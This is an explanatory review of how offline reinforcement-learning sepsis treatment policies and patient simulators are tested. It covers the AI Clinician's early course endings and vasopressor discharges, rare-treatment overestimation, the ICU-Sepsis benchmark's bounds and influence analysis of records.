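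They used two rules to select cases. One, meant to find surprisingly aggressive treatment, picks out states in which doctors gave the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time and usually gave something much milder. The team chose a state whose measurements were mostly normal, apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Doctors most often gave these patients 30 ml of fluid, probably just enough to keep an intravenous line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and 0.13 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute.

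The other rule is to find cases with surprisingly good simulated outcomes. For each recorded course in the test data, the researchers simulated five courses from the same first state under the learned policy. They subtracted the patient's actual reward from the average simulated reward, then averaged these differences over all patients who started in that state. They looked for cases among the states with the largest average differences.

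For each selected patient, they plotted the simulated blood pressure, heart rate and doses beside the real ones. They also read all the clinical notes from the stay, which contain much information that the model's states leave out.

#### A woman recovering from heart surgery

The patient chosen for surprisingly aggressive treatment came to hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath. She had coronary bypass surgery and went to intensive care the same day. Doctors started fluids and vasopressors about eight hours later, and around the twelfth hour her scans showed signs of fluid in the lungs. By the twentieth hour, when the simulations began, doctors had stopped these treatments or greatly reduced them. They later gave her drugs to remove excess fluid. She left intensive care the day after the operation and went home on the fifth day.

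The learned policy would have restarted both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have raised her risk of more fluid in her lungs. In two of the five simulated courses she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most of them she was still on the drug when she left. Doctors normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch her for a while before discharging her from intensive care.

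Her simulated blood pressure also responded too slowly. Vasopressors act within about half an hour, and in her real record the pressure had risen by the step after the dose, but in the simulations it had barely changed by then. In one simulation, she received 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per minute between hours 32 and 36, a dose in the AI Clinician's top level, but her pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44. The simulated values are medians for each cluster of patients, so the plots can show a rise only when she changes cluster. The delay still matters because the policy sets her next dose from her cluster alone.

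#### A man with lung cancer

The patient chosen for a surprisingly good outcome had collapsed. Doctors ruled out a heart attack and found fluid around his right lung and a large mass, which proved to be stage IIIA lung cancer. The tumour had probably caused both the collapse and a pneumonia. Draining more than a litre of fluid helped him quickly, and doctors began to reduce his vasopressors 44 hours into the recorded course. But the cancer remained, and twelve days after the course ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. He died soon afterwards.

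In all five simulations, the patient survived for at least 90 days under a policy that restricted both fluids and vasopressors, although neither could have treated his cancer. Two of the simulated courses ended after four hours and another after twelve, whereas the average stay in intensive care lasts 3.3 days.

The tumour was not in the model's data, and at first his doctors did not know about it either. But the rebuilt model also had less information about chronic illness than the original paper suggests, because the published code omits one of the 48 variables, the Elixhauser index, which summarises a patient's other diseases.

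#### How much two patients can show

The second rule would find striking cases even if the model were perfect. If patients in some state have a 90% chance of survival, five simulations in a row will all end in survival 59% of the time. This is equally true for the one patient in ten who really died. Because the rule selects the largest gaps, it will tend to pick such patients. Averaging over everyone who started in the same state reduces this problem, but helps little when few patients did.

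Komorowski and colleagues had already objected to this kind of evidence when Jeter and colleagues published one patient's course from a different model. They wrote that they "do not believe in 'proof-by-example'", since outliers are always expected. Ji and colleagues also accept that two cases do not prove a model is flawed. They used the cases to decide what to measure in the full dataset, and those measurements are the stronger evidence.

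### Why the model ends courses too early

To find out whether early discharge was a general problem, Ji and colleagues simulated courses under the doctors' policy, so that the learned policy could not be the cause. The real course lengths formed a bell curve, apart from the many courses that reached the 20-step limit. In the simulation, courses became steadily less common as length increased, and far too many were short. They note that comparing average lengths, as the developers did in their 2019 test, can hide this difference.

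Much of the problem came from how the AI Clinician's code handled patients who were still in intensive care when the data window closed. The code cut their records at 20 steps and added one more transition straight to survival or death, depending on whether the patient was alive at 90 days. Ji and colleagues call this *censoring with terminal rewards*. In statistics, censoring means that observation stops before the event of interest.

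Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors gave a high vasopressor dose 200 times to patients in a certain state of shock, and no patient died or left intensive care in the next four hours. On 20 of those occasions, the patient had reached the twentieth step. Twelve of these 20 patients were alive at 90 days and eight were not, so the processed data contain 12 immediate moves to survival and eight to death. The model therefore gives every patient who receives this dose in this state a 6% chance of being discharged alive and a 4% chance of dying within four hours, even on the first day. A simulated patient who stays in this state on the same dose has a 27% chance of reaching an ending within three steps (1 − 0.9³), although no real patient did.

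Ji and colleagues found this pattern in the rebuilt model. At each step, they compared the model's average probability that a course would end immediately, given the recorded states and treatments, with the share of remaining courses that did end. Over the steps before the twentieth, the model's probabilities were too high. In the data, every remaining course ends at the twentieth step. The model cannot reproduce this because its states do not separate patients by time step, so it spreads those endings over earlier steps.

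These errors can raise a policy's estimated value because earlier rewards are discounted less and a simulated patient who exits early as a survivor can no longer die in the model.

One remedy is to leave out the added transitions when estimating how courses end. In the example, the probability of an immediate ending would then be 0 out of 180. Researchers would still need a way to use what happened to the 20 patients afterwards, such as a separate model that predicts 90-day survival from a patient's condition at the cut. They could also make the time step part of the state, but this would spread the same patients over up to 20 times as many states.

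### Discharge while still on vasopressors

Ji and colleagues looked at courses that ended with discharge and survival. The patient was still on a vasopressor at the end of 4.9% of the 8,271 such courses in the training data, compared with 52.8% of those simulated under the learned policy. The final dose was large, meaning in the upper half of non-zero doses, in 2.6% of these training courses and 31.2% of the simulated ones.

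Two features of the data make discharge on a vasopressor look more normal than it is. The records keep only the highest dose in each four-hour block, so a patient who came off the drug in the first hour and left in the fourth appears to have left on it. The 20-step limit adds more cases by cutting some treatment courses short. Of the 1,714 shortened courses in the training data whose patients survived, 10.3% ended on a vasopressor.

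Neither figure comes close to 52.8%. Most of the increase must come from the learned policy, because a model built by counting would reproduce the recorded share almost exactly under the doctors' policy. It reproduces average mortality for the same reason. The learned policy prescribes vasopressors more often than doctors do. It also chooses the treatments with the best modelled results, including doses that doctors rarely gave. A model that closely matches past practice can therefore still give misleading results when a new policy chooses the treatments.

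Simulators written by hand can rule out discharges of patients who are still on vasopressors. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator with four physiological measurements and three treatments. A patient goes home only when all four measurements are normal and all three treatments have stopped. Researchers could add a similar rule to a learned model by blocking any move from a vasopressor dose straight to discharge. That would remove the implausible discharges, but it would not correct the drug's other modelled effects, and researchers could no longer use the share of discharges on vasopressors as a warning.

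### Four tests of a transition model

The findings on the rebuilt AI Clinician suggest four tests that researchers can apply to other patient models.

| Test | Comparison | Warning sign | Result for the rebuilt AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of lengths | Histograms of real courses and of courses simulated under the doctors' policy | Many simulated courses end within a few steps | Bell shape in the data, steady decay in the simulation |
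| Calibration of ending probabilities | At each step, the predicted chance of ending and the share of remaining courses that ended | Predictions too high before the data window closes | Too high before the twentieth step |
| Drug response time | Blood pressure after a vasopressor dose, in records and simulations | No rise, or a rise many hours late | A delay of about eight hours in one simulated course |
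| Last treatment before discharge | Share of surviving discharges on a vasopressor, in records and under the learned policy | A share far above the recorded one | 52.8%, compared with 4.9% in the data |

The test of lengths needs a simulation that follows the doctors' policy, because a better policy might really shorten stays. The test of the last treatment needs one that follows the learned policy, because a counted model passes almost automatically under the doctors' policy. The test of the ending probabilities works best when it treats survival and death separately, because too many early deaths and too few early discharges could cancel out. All four tests are stricter when they use patients whose records did not go into the model.

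The test of drug response is the hardest to interpret. Doctors start vasopressors when blood pressure is falling, so the recorded change after a dose reflects both the drug's effect and the course of the disease. For a fair comparison, the simulated patients need to start from the same states and receive the same doses as the real ones. Ji and colleagues observed the delay in one patient's simulations and did not measure response times across the dataset, so this result is weaker than the other three.

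Another check is to simulate random treatment. In the *ICU-Sepsis* benchmark, whose developers largely followed the AI Clinician's method, 78% of patients survive under random treatment and 88% under the best possible policy. In the AI Clinician's data, 77.5% of patients survived under their doctors. Random treatment is less extreme than it sounds, because the benchmark effectively limits it to doses that doctors gave more than 20 times in the same state. Even so, the similar survival rates suggest that the choice among those doses makes little difference in the model, or that doctors choose no better than chance, which few clinicians would accept. But the best policy cuts deaths from 22% to 12%, so the model also implies that the right doses would save almost half of the patients who die. The developers say that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

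### Newer patient simulators

Researchers now train neural networks to generate whole hospital stays, and often call the results medical world models or digital twins. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of this work, argues that a plausible simulated course does not prove that the simulator is reliable. For simulated hospital records, it recommends checking how often events occur, in what order, which measurements are missing, and whether any patterns come from hospital routine instead of illness.

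Some published tests measure only how closely simulated records resemble real ones. In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026), the rates at which major laboratory tests occurred together in simulated and real records had a correlation above 0.999. This shows that the simulator has learned which tests doctors order together, but a simulated patient can have a realistic set of tests and still respond to a drug in an impossible way.

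*The Potential of Digital Twins in Stroke Care*, a review, describes a simulator that Allen and colleagues built in 2021 from the records of more than 1,000 stroke patients. A classifier trained to tell simulated data from real data did no better than chance, with an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a simulator can pass this test and still produce some impossible patient courses. If 5% of simulated courses were impossible and the rest were indistinguishable from real ones, even the best possible classifier would reach an AUC of only 0.525, but a policy-learning method could still find and exploit that 5%.

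#### A simulated intensive care unit

*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison. The team trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV to predict 64 patient variables and 25 types of event, mainly so that hospitals could test plans for beds and staff. The model predicted individual risks well, with an AUC of 0.937 for death in hospital. The team then simulated 16 courses of up to 14 days for each of 670 patients kept out of training, 10,720 in total.

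| Measure | Real patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in intensive care | 2.80 days | 2.92 days |
| Left intensive care alive | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| Died in intensive care | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Started respiratory support | 29.7% | 44.2% |
| Started circulatory support | 27.3% | 42.7% |
| Average respiratory episode with a recorded stop | 38.7 hours | 20.6 hours |
| Respiratory episodes with no recorded stop | 10.6% | 40.0% |

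The average stay is only about three hours too long, but deaths are too rare and treatments start far too often. The last row resembles the AI Clinician's discharges on vasopressors. A new respiratory episode occurred in 44.2% of simulated courses and 40% of episodes never stopped, so at least 17.7% of courses must have ended with support still running. Because only 7.9% of courses ended in death or were still going on day 14, roughly one simulated patient in ten, or more, must have left intensive care alive with respiratory support still on. Some of these cases may reflect record-keeping gaps that the model learned to reproduce, since the real data also lack a stop for one episode in ten.

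These errors remained after Li and colleagues adjusted the model's event rates on separate validation data. Their results again show how little averages can distinguish between models. They compared the neural network with two much simpler models with only five states: no organ support, support for one organ system, support for two, discharge and death. One was a Markov model, in which the chance of each move depended only on the current state and the time since admission. The other was a semi-Markov model, which also used the time a patient had spent in the current state. The average error in the hourly share of patients in each state was 1.58% for the neural network, 1.53% for the Markov model and 1.24% for the semi-Markov model.

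The models differed more clearly in timing. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions of when patients first received organ support. It was 1.8 hours for the semi-Markov model, 8.1 for the neural network and 10.1 for the Markov model. Allowing for time already spent in a state, as the semi-Markov model does, could also help with the AI Clinician's early endings, because a patient who had just entered a state would no longer have the same chance of leaving it as one who had been there for two days.

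The neural network did better on a test of whether predictions account for patients' earlier history. Li and colleagues matched 404 pairs of patients who had just entered the state of support for one organ system. One patient in each pair had come from no support and was getting worse, while the other had come from support for two systems and was improving. Those getting worse were 6.7 percentage points less likely to come off support within 24 hours, and the neural network predicted a difference of 6.4 points. Both simpler models predicted no difference, because their states did not record where a patient had come from. The neural network's close agreement may be partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval for the real difference ran from 0.3 to 12.9 points. Researchers could easily adapt the test to sepsis by comparing patients whose vasopressor dose had just gone up with patients in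 the same state whose dose had just gone down, and checking whether the model's predictions differ as the real outcomes do.

#### Testing the response to a changed treatment

All these comparisons concern patients under their doctors' usual care, but a model for choosing treatments must also predict what happens when the treatment changes. Vallée (2026), in *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support*, argues that accuracy under past practice is not enough for this purpose. He recommends that developers state which patients, treatments and time horizons their model is valid for, and where it is known to fail.

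Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention Granularity Matters*, tested whether an existing intensive-care model called Clin-JEPA responds to treatment at all. The model turns a written description of each hour's measurements and treatments into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and predicts the next hour's patient embedding. The researchers took 1,019 occasions on which a patient started invasive ventilation. They kept the patient's history fixed and changed the ventilator settings in the record, using values from a real patient with a similar recent course. They measured the response as

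d = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖,

where z is the prediction from the original record and z′ the prediction from the edited one.

Changing the oxygen setting alone moved predictions by an average d of 0.031, while changing all the ventilator settings together moved them by 0.049. Changing them all also had a larger effect than changing any of the other four settings alone, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the edit. They suggest that changing one setting at a time may understate how sensitive a model is to treatment. An edit can also make a record inconsistent. For example, the data include a total dose for all vasopressors combined, which has to be recalculated when one vasopressor is changed. Because d measures only how far a prediction moved, and not in which direction, a model that predicted a fall in blood pressure after a vasopressor could score as highly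 as one that predicted a rise.

To test the direction and size of a simulated patient's response, researchers need something to compare it with. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) suggests using mechanistic models, which are equations for how the body works, as an independent check. In the *MedGym* benchmark, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) build such equations into the simulator itself and let a neural network learn what the equations miss. This can keep simulated patients closer to known physiology, but the same equations can then no longer serve as an independent check.

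Another option is to compare simulated patients with real patients who received the alternative treatment. *Organ-Agents* (2025), which presents a simulator based on language models, did this for the timing of fluids. It simulated a delay for patients who had received fluids early, and early fluids for patients who had received them late. It then matched each simulated group with similar real patients who had actually received fluids at that time, and compared physiological measurements and a score for severity of illness. The paper concluded that the simulator has "strong counterfactual simulation capabilities".

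This design tests the response to treatment more directly than any comparison under usual care, but confounding can still distort the result. If doctors gave early fluids to patients who looked sicker in ways the records do not show, a simulator that had learned this bias could match what happened to the real patients and still be wrong about the effect of the fluids. The comparison also needs enough real patients who received the alternative treatment, and hardly any received some of the doses that learned policies recommend.

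## Can the records say anything about treatments doctors rarely gave?

A method that searches for the treatment with the highest estimated value tends to pick treatments with very few records. Suppose 92% of patients survive on each of five treatments, and doctors gave one treatment to 161 patients and each of the other four to six patients. The estimate for the common treatment will usually fall within about four points of 92%. Each rare treatment has a 60% chance of showing no deaths, and the chance that at least one of the four shows none is over 97%. The method then ranks a treatment with no deaths first. Even if survival on the rare treatments were only 80%, at least one of them would show no deaths 70% of the time.

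*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* explains that an algorithm that learns by trial and error can correct this kind of overestimate, because it will try the overrated action and observe the result. With a fixed set of records, nothing corrects the error. The error also spreads, because the value of each decision depends on the values of the states that follow, so any earlier treatment that leads to the overrated one starts to look better too.

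### Six survivors out of six

*Trajectory Inspection* gives a real example from the rebuilt AI Clinician. The state of the woman recovering from heart surgery occurs 632 times in the training data. Doctors made their most common choice, a little fluid and no vasopressor, 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived while 13 died. Doctors gave the policy's much more aggressive treatment only six times, and all six patients survived.

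With rewards of +100 and −100, the rare treatment has an average reward of 100, while the common one has

(148 × 100 − 13 × 100) / 161 ≈ 84.

But if the two treatments were equally good, six survivors in a row would occur with probability (148/161)⁶, or about 60%. When all six patients survive, the exact 95% confidence interval for the survival rate starts at about 54%, the value of p for which p⁶ = 0.025. The six records are therefore compatible with a treatment after which nearly half of patients die. The interval for the common treatment runs from about 87% to 96%.

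The AI Clinician averages the values of the states the six patients moved to next, rather than their final outcomes. Those values also depend on other patients, but the six records determine which states the model predicts will follow the treatment.

The six patients were not a random sample either. A doctor who gives nearly a litre of fluid and a vasopressor to someone with mostly normal measurements has probably noticed something that the state leaves out, such as a recent operation. If such patients usually recover, the treatment will look good. More records of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias.

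### How often the AI Clinician recommends rare treatments

Ji and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other states, using the 100 in which doctors had chosen the recommended treatment least often. On average, the recommended treatment made up 1.5% of decisions in a state (6.4 records), while the most common treatment made up 35.7% (154.5 records). In 99 of these states, the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87 of them, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of non-zero doses.

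The researchers selected these states because doctors rarely gave the recommended treatment, so a low percentage is expected. But the states accounted for 26.2% of all recorded transitions, about twice the share that 100 average states out of 750 would have. The AI Clinician's code removes any treatment that doctors gave fewer than five times in a state, so with an average of 6.4 records, many of the recommendations must have only just met that limit.

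Komorowski and colleagues had given a more reassuring figure in their 2019 reply to critics. In 513 of the original model's 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. They concluded that the system "does not suggest rare decisions that were nearly never taken in real life".

The two findings are compatible because 237 states fall outside the reassuring group, and the 100 that Ji and colleagues studied could all be among them. A 5% share is also small, since each of the 25 dose combinations would get 4% if doctors chose at random. The original training data contained roughly 260 decisions per state, so 5% of an average state is 13 records. If 92% of patients survive whatever they receive, all 13 records will come from survivors about a third of the time. Counting states also gives each one equal weight, although some contain far more patients than others.

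### Requiring a minimum number of records

The simplest remedy is to raise the limit. *ICU-Sepsis*, a benchmark adapted from the AI Clinician's method, does this. It has 716 states, built from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. Survival earns a reward of 1 and death earns 0, without discounting, so a policy's value is the share of simulated patients who survive. Researchers can download the transition probabilities without applying for access to patient data.

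The benchmark permits a treatment in a state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. To see the effect of this limit, the developers built a second version with the AI Clinician's limit of five and calculated the best possible policy in each version.

| | Patients' records | Limit of 20 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival under the doctors' policy | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Survival under the best policy | – | 88% | 96% |
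| Average length under the best policy, in steps | 13.3 (doctors) | 11.0 | 24.8 |

The model implies that the right doses would save all but 4% of sepsis patients, which is not believable. The developers suspected that the best policy relied on rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. To test this, they removed permitted treatments at random and had the policy choose at random from the rest whenever its preferred treatment was gone. They repeated this 32 times. The results varied more with the limit of five, as they would if the policy depended on a few treatments that had looked good by chance.

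The long courses suggest how this exploitation works. In the records, roughly 1.7% of four-hour steps end in death. At that rate, a treatment with six records has a 90% chance of showing no immediate death, in which case the model gives immediate death a probability of zero. Without discounting, waiting doesn't lower a policy's value, so the policy can move a patient from one such treatment to another until a transition to survival comes up.

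By the same arithmetic, a treatment with 21 records still has about a 70% chance of showing no immediate death, so a limit of 20 reduces the problem but leaves many estimates of zero risk in the model. The fall from 96% to 88% doesn't measure how much of the original gain was false, because a stricter limit also removes treatments that were better. The benchmark counts each decision separately, so a patient who stays in one state on one dose for five steps contributes five of the 21 records.

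The limit also excludes most combinations of state and treatment. In the current version of the benchmark, only 2,238 of 17,825 meet it, or about three treatments per state. The rest are *unsupported actions*, treatments with too few records in a state for researchers to estimate their effects there. Doctors choose an unsupported action in about 12% of decisions.

#### Copying the doctors where records are few

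A policy can keep giving rare treatments as often as doctors did, rather than banning them. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a rule that copies the existing policy's probability for every action with too few records and optimises only the rest. Suppose that doctors in some state choose treatment A 60% of the time, B 30%, C 8% and D 2%, and that C and D are too rare to judge. The new policy still gives C 8% of the time and D 2%, and moves the remaining 90% to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. A looser variant may give C and D less often than doctors do, but never more often. It lacks the first rule's mathematical guarantee, although it was even safer in the paper's experiments.

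The guarantee concerns how much worse than the existing policy the new one could be. Building on earlier work, Laroche and colleagues give a number of records per state and action that is enough to keep the loss below ζ:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, V the largest possible value and δ the accepted chance of failure. For a model of the AI Clinician's size (S = 750, A = 25, V = 100, γ = 0.99), with a tolerated loss of 10 points and a 5% chance of failure, N is over four billion. The formula covers the worst case, and far fewer records may be enough in practice. But no hospital database has enough records for the guarantee, so researchers have to choose the limit themselves. A higher limit makes the policy safer but leaves it less room to improve on the doctors.

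The rule also assumes that the existing policy is known. In a hospital, researchers must estimate it from the same records, and the estimate is least accurate for rare treatments, where the rule copies the existing policy.

### Conservative learning

A minimum count is awkward for neural networks, which estimate a value for every treatment and may never see exactly the same state twice. Conservative methods lower the estimates for poorly represented treatments instead. The best known is conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it, the method adds a penalty to the usual prediction error. Averaged over the recorded steps, the penalty is

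α × [ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)],

where the sum runs over all treatments and a_rec is the one that the doctor gave. The first term acts like a soft version of the highest Q-value in the state, so reducing it pushes down whichever treatments look best. The second term pushes the doctors' actual choices back up. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the usual range at 1 to 10, though some versions adjust it automatically.

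If the model keeps a separate value for each state and treatment, one can work out where the two forces balance:

Q = target − α × (w / b − 1)

The target is the value ordinary Q-learning would assign. Here b is the share of decisions in which doctors chose the treatment, and w is the treatment's exp Q divided by the sum of exp Q over all treatments. A treatment loses value when w exceeds b, meaning that its estimated value gives it more weight than doctors' choices did.

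In the heart-surgery state, with only the two treatments and rewards rescaled to +1 and −1, the targets are 1.00 for the rare treatment and 0.84 for the common one. Doctors gave the rare treatment in 6 of the 167 records and the common one in the other 161. Even with α at 0.1, the rare treatment's value falls to about 0.17 and the common one's rises slightly to 0.87. The common treatment now ranks higher, which is the cautious result when only six records include the rare one.

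However, the formula contains the doctors' shares and not the number of records. With ten times as many patients, all 60 on the rare treatment might survive, compared with 1,480 of 1,610 on the common one. The interval for the rare treatment would then start at 94%, which is good evidence of higher survival (unless those patients were healthier to begin with). The penalty would be the same, and the better treatment would still rank below the common one unless researchers reduced α. They can't find the right α directly from the records, because they would need to know how good the rare treatments are.

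*Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (2026) penalises whole treatment plans that look unlike the recorded ones. It acknowledges that such a method may miss the best treatment if it lies far outside past practice, and may reinforce poor habits. This matters in sepsis, where researchers turned to patient records partly in the hope of finding something better than current care.

Conservative policies can still choose unsupported actions. On the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, a conservative Q-learning policy did so in 0.7% of its decisions. A policy from batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the choice to treatments that resemble the doctors', did so in 3.4%. In another approach, a model trained to imitate doctors proposes a few treatments, and a value estimate is used to choose among them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline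 Value-Guided Selection* uses a language model for the proposals, but notes that this does not guarantee enough records for every treatment selected. The imitating model gives some probability to all 25 treatment combinations, including any that doctors never used in similar patients.

### Two ways to fill the gaps

A benchmark needs a rule for what happens when a policy chooses an unsupported action. By default, ICU-Sepsis treats the choice as a random pick from the treatments permitted in that state. Its developers wanted the benchmark to work with software that requires every action to be available in every state. They decided against making unsupported actions lead straight to death, because an algorithm could then improve its score dramatically just by learning to avoid them, but ICU-Sepsis offers that as an option.

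Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, show how much this choice affects a policy's value. They call the default the *mean rule* and the alternative the *terminate rule*. A policy that picks at random among all 25 combinations has a value of 0.78 under the mean rule but 0.01 under the terminate rule, because 99% of its simulated patients receive an unsupported action at some point. The doctors' own policy falls from 0.78 to 0.42.

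Because of the mean rule, the benchmark also cannot test whether caution helps. Any policy that chooses unsupported actions gets the same score as a policy that replaces each of them with a random permitted treatment. Avoiding rare doses therefore doesn't improve a method's score, even if those doses would harm real patients.

#### A range instead of a single value

The records cannot show which rule is closer to the truth, but Alif and colleagues prove that the two rules can serve as limits on a policy's value. The terminate rule gives the lower limit, because an unsupported action cannot do worse than kill every patient who receives it.

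The mean rule gives an upper bound if giving a rare treatment once, and then following the policy as usual, leads to survival no better than giving a random permitted treatment at that step. The researchers call this assumption *no hidden benefit*. It would hold, for example, if the rare treatment worked like the usual ones but carried some extra risk of death. The released transition probabilities cannot be used to confirm the assumption.

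Without it, the upper bound must assume that every unsupported action could be a cure. The upper bound then equals the lower bound plus the probability that a patient receives at least one such action. For the doctors' policy, this gives 0.416 + 0.476 = 0.892.

| Policy on ICU-Sepsis | Chance of at least one unsupported action | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
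|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using permitted treatments only | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, unsupported actions blocked | 0 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, not blocked | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Conservative Q-learning, not blocked | 0.036 | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Doctors | 0.476 | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random choice | 0.989 | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One policy is *certified* to beat another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The blocked version of BCQ never chooses an unsupported action, so its value is 0.803 whatever those actions do. If we assume the doctors' rare treatments have no hidden benefit, the doctors' value is at most 0.782, and blocked BCQ is certified to beat them. Without that assumption, the doctors' value could be as high as 0.892, and the comparison is undecided.

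The certificate fails if the doctors' rare treatments provide about a fifth of the largest possible hidden benefit. That maximum is 0.892 − 0.782, or 11 percentage points, and the gap between 0.803 and 0.782 is about 2.2 points before rounding.

That is plausible, because doctors who depart from the usual dose often have a reason, so their rare treatments may suit the particular patients who receive them. The assumption is more plausible for a policy that picks rare doses because a few patients who received them happened to do well. But of the 18 other policies in the researchers' fixed comparison, 11 are certified to beat the doctors with the assumption, and none without it.

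The hospital records behind the benchmark do, however, provide some outside evidence about the doctors' treatments. In those records 77% of patients survived, a figure that includes everyone who received a rare treatment. This is close to the mean rule's 0.78, so if the rest of the model is sound, the doctors' rare treatments probably worked about as well overall as the rule assumes. A policy that nobody has used has no observed survival rate for this comparison.

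#### How many comparisons survive

Alif and colleagues applied the test to 50 policies from 20 learning methods and repeated it on 50 simulated datasets. With the assumption, 72.9% of all pairs of policies had a certified winner, compared with 53.5% without it. But in nearly all of these pairs, neither policy ever chose an unsupported action, so how the gaps were filled could not affect the result. Among the pairs where it could, only 6.6% had a certified winner without the assumption.

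That share rises to 46.3% if we assume no hidden benefit, but many of the additional results are fragile. If the losing policy may receive a tenth of its largest possible hidden benefit, the share drops to 24.9%. That tenth can be very small, amounting to only 0.4 percentage points of survival for the unblocked BCQ policy. The mean rule ranks that policy third of the 19 in the fixed comparison, but the policy's range is too wide to certify that it beats any of the others, including random choice.

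### Testing the bounds on a simulator

Since nobody knows the true values on ICU-Sepsis, the researchers tested their method on the sepsis simulator that Tang and Wiens had used to compare estimation methods. They generated 2,000 or 10,000 hospital stays, applied the benchmark's procedure with a limit of five or 20 records, and compared the certified results with the true values.

The researchers first gave the benchmark the simulator's true transition probabilities for all supported actions. None of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. An error was mathematically impossible in 110,330 of them, so only the other 41,907, which relied on no hidden benefit, are informative. Where the method did not name a winner, the mean rule's ranking was wrong 60.5% of the time and the terminate rule's 15.7%.

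The assumption suits the sepsis simulator because most of the simulator's unsupported actions are harmful. Alif and colleagues also generated artificial decision problems in which they deliberately made rare actions better than common ones. In those problems, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong, while those that didn't rely on it remained correct.

A real benchmark also has to estimate the transition probabilities of supported actions. When the researchers did so on the sepsis simulator, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong. Choosing the same number of pairs by the largest differences in score gave error rates between 8.1% and 15.0%, depending on the score, so the certificates offered no clear advantage. Most of the errors involved two policies that never chose an unsupported action. In the setting with 2,000 stays and a limit of five, all 89 certified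 wins by five methods over the same rival were wrong. Treatments that just passed the limit had misleading estimates, and the methods that gained from them were those that planned most directly from the estimates.

Allowing for this uncertainty is possible, but fewer comparisons can then be certified. In seven test settings, including the artificial problems, recalculating the bounds on resampled patients cut the error rate from 11.0% to 2.4%, but it also cut the share of pairs with a certified winner from 80.2% to 49.6%. This procedure carries no guarantee. Confidence limits that do carry one were so wide, even with 10,000 stays, that they certified no comparisons.

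Errors in how the states are defined can do more damage. In one test, the researchers hid from the benchmark whether each patient had diabetes, which the simulated doctors could see. As a result, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the benchmark included diabetes. Unsupported actions hardly mattered in this test, because the best policy would have gained almost nothing from them. Hiding blood glucose as well lowered the error rate to 9.8%, so hiding more information does not always do more harm. ICU-Sepsis groups real patients into about 700 clusters and omits much of what their doctors knew. Nobody can measure how many of its comparisons are wrong for the same reason, because the true values are unknown.

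## Does the policy's estimated value depend on a few unusual patients?

Even if doctors gave every recommended treatment fairly often, the estimate of a policy's value can depend heavily on a few records. A confidence interval may not show this, and it doesn't identify the records. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) proposed *influence analysis*, which finds the records whose removal changes the estimate most, so that a clinician can check them.

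### Removing one record at a time

The method removes one transition at a time, meaning one step of one patient's course: the state, the treatment, the reward and the next state. If v is the policy's estimated value and v₋ⱼ is the estimate without transition j, the influence of j is

Iⱼ = v₋ⱼ − v.

The normalised influence, |Iⱼ| / |v|, is the absolute value of a transition's influence divided by that of the original estimate. Gottesman and colleagues flag any transition whose normalised influence exceeds 5%. Repeating the whole evaluation for each of several thousand transitions would be slow, so they derived exact shortcuts for importance sampling and for two forms of FQE.

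Their experiments mostly use a form of FQE that values a treatment by averaging over the recorded patients who received it in similar states.

Suppose there are four such patients, and adding each patient's reward to her discounted future value gives 80, 70, 90 and −40. The average is 50, and without the fourth patient it would be 80. If one in five patients would reach this state under the policy, removing the fourth patient raises the policy's overall value by about 6 points, ignoring discounting. If the overall value is 60, her normalised influence is 10% and the method flags her. With 40 similar patients and the same average, removing her would change that average by only (50 + 40) / 39, or about 2.3 points, and the overall value by less than 1%.

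The 5% threshold is a convention, and its meaning depends on how researchers scale the reward. If survival earns +100 and death −100, a record that changes estimated survival by one percentage point changes the value by 2, which is 2.5% of a value of 80 but 40% of a value of 5. If survival earned 1 and death 0, the same change in survival would be 1.1% of the value in the first case and 1.9% in the second, both below the threshold.

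### Three possible verdicts

If no transition exceeds the threshold, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the estimate appears reliable. They add that the method is "not exhaustive", because an evaluation can fail in many other ways.

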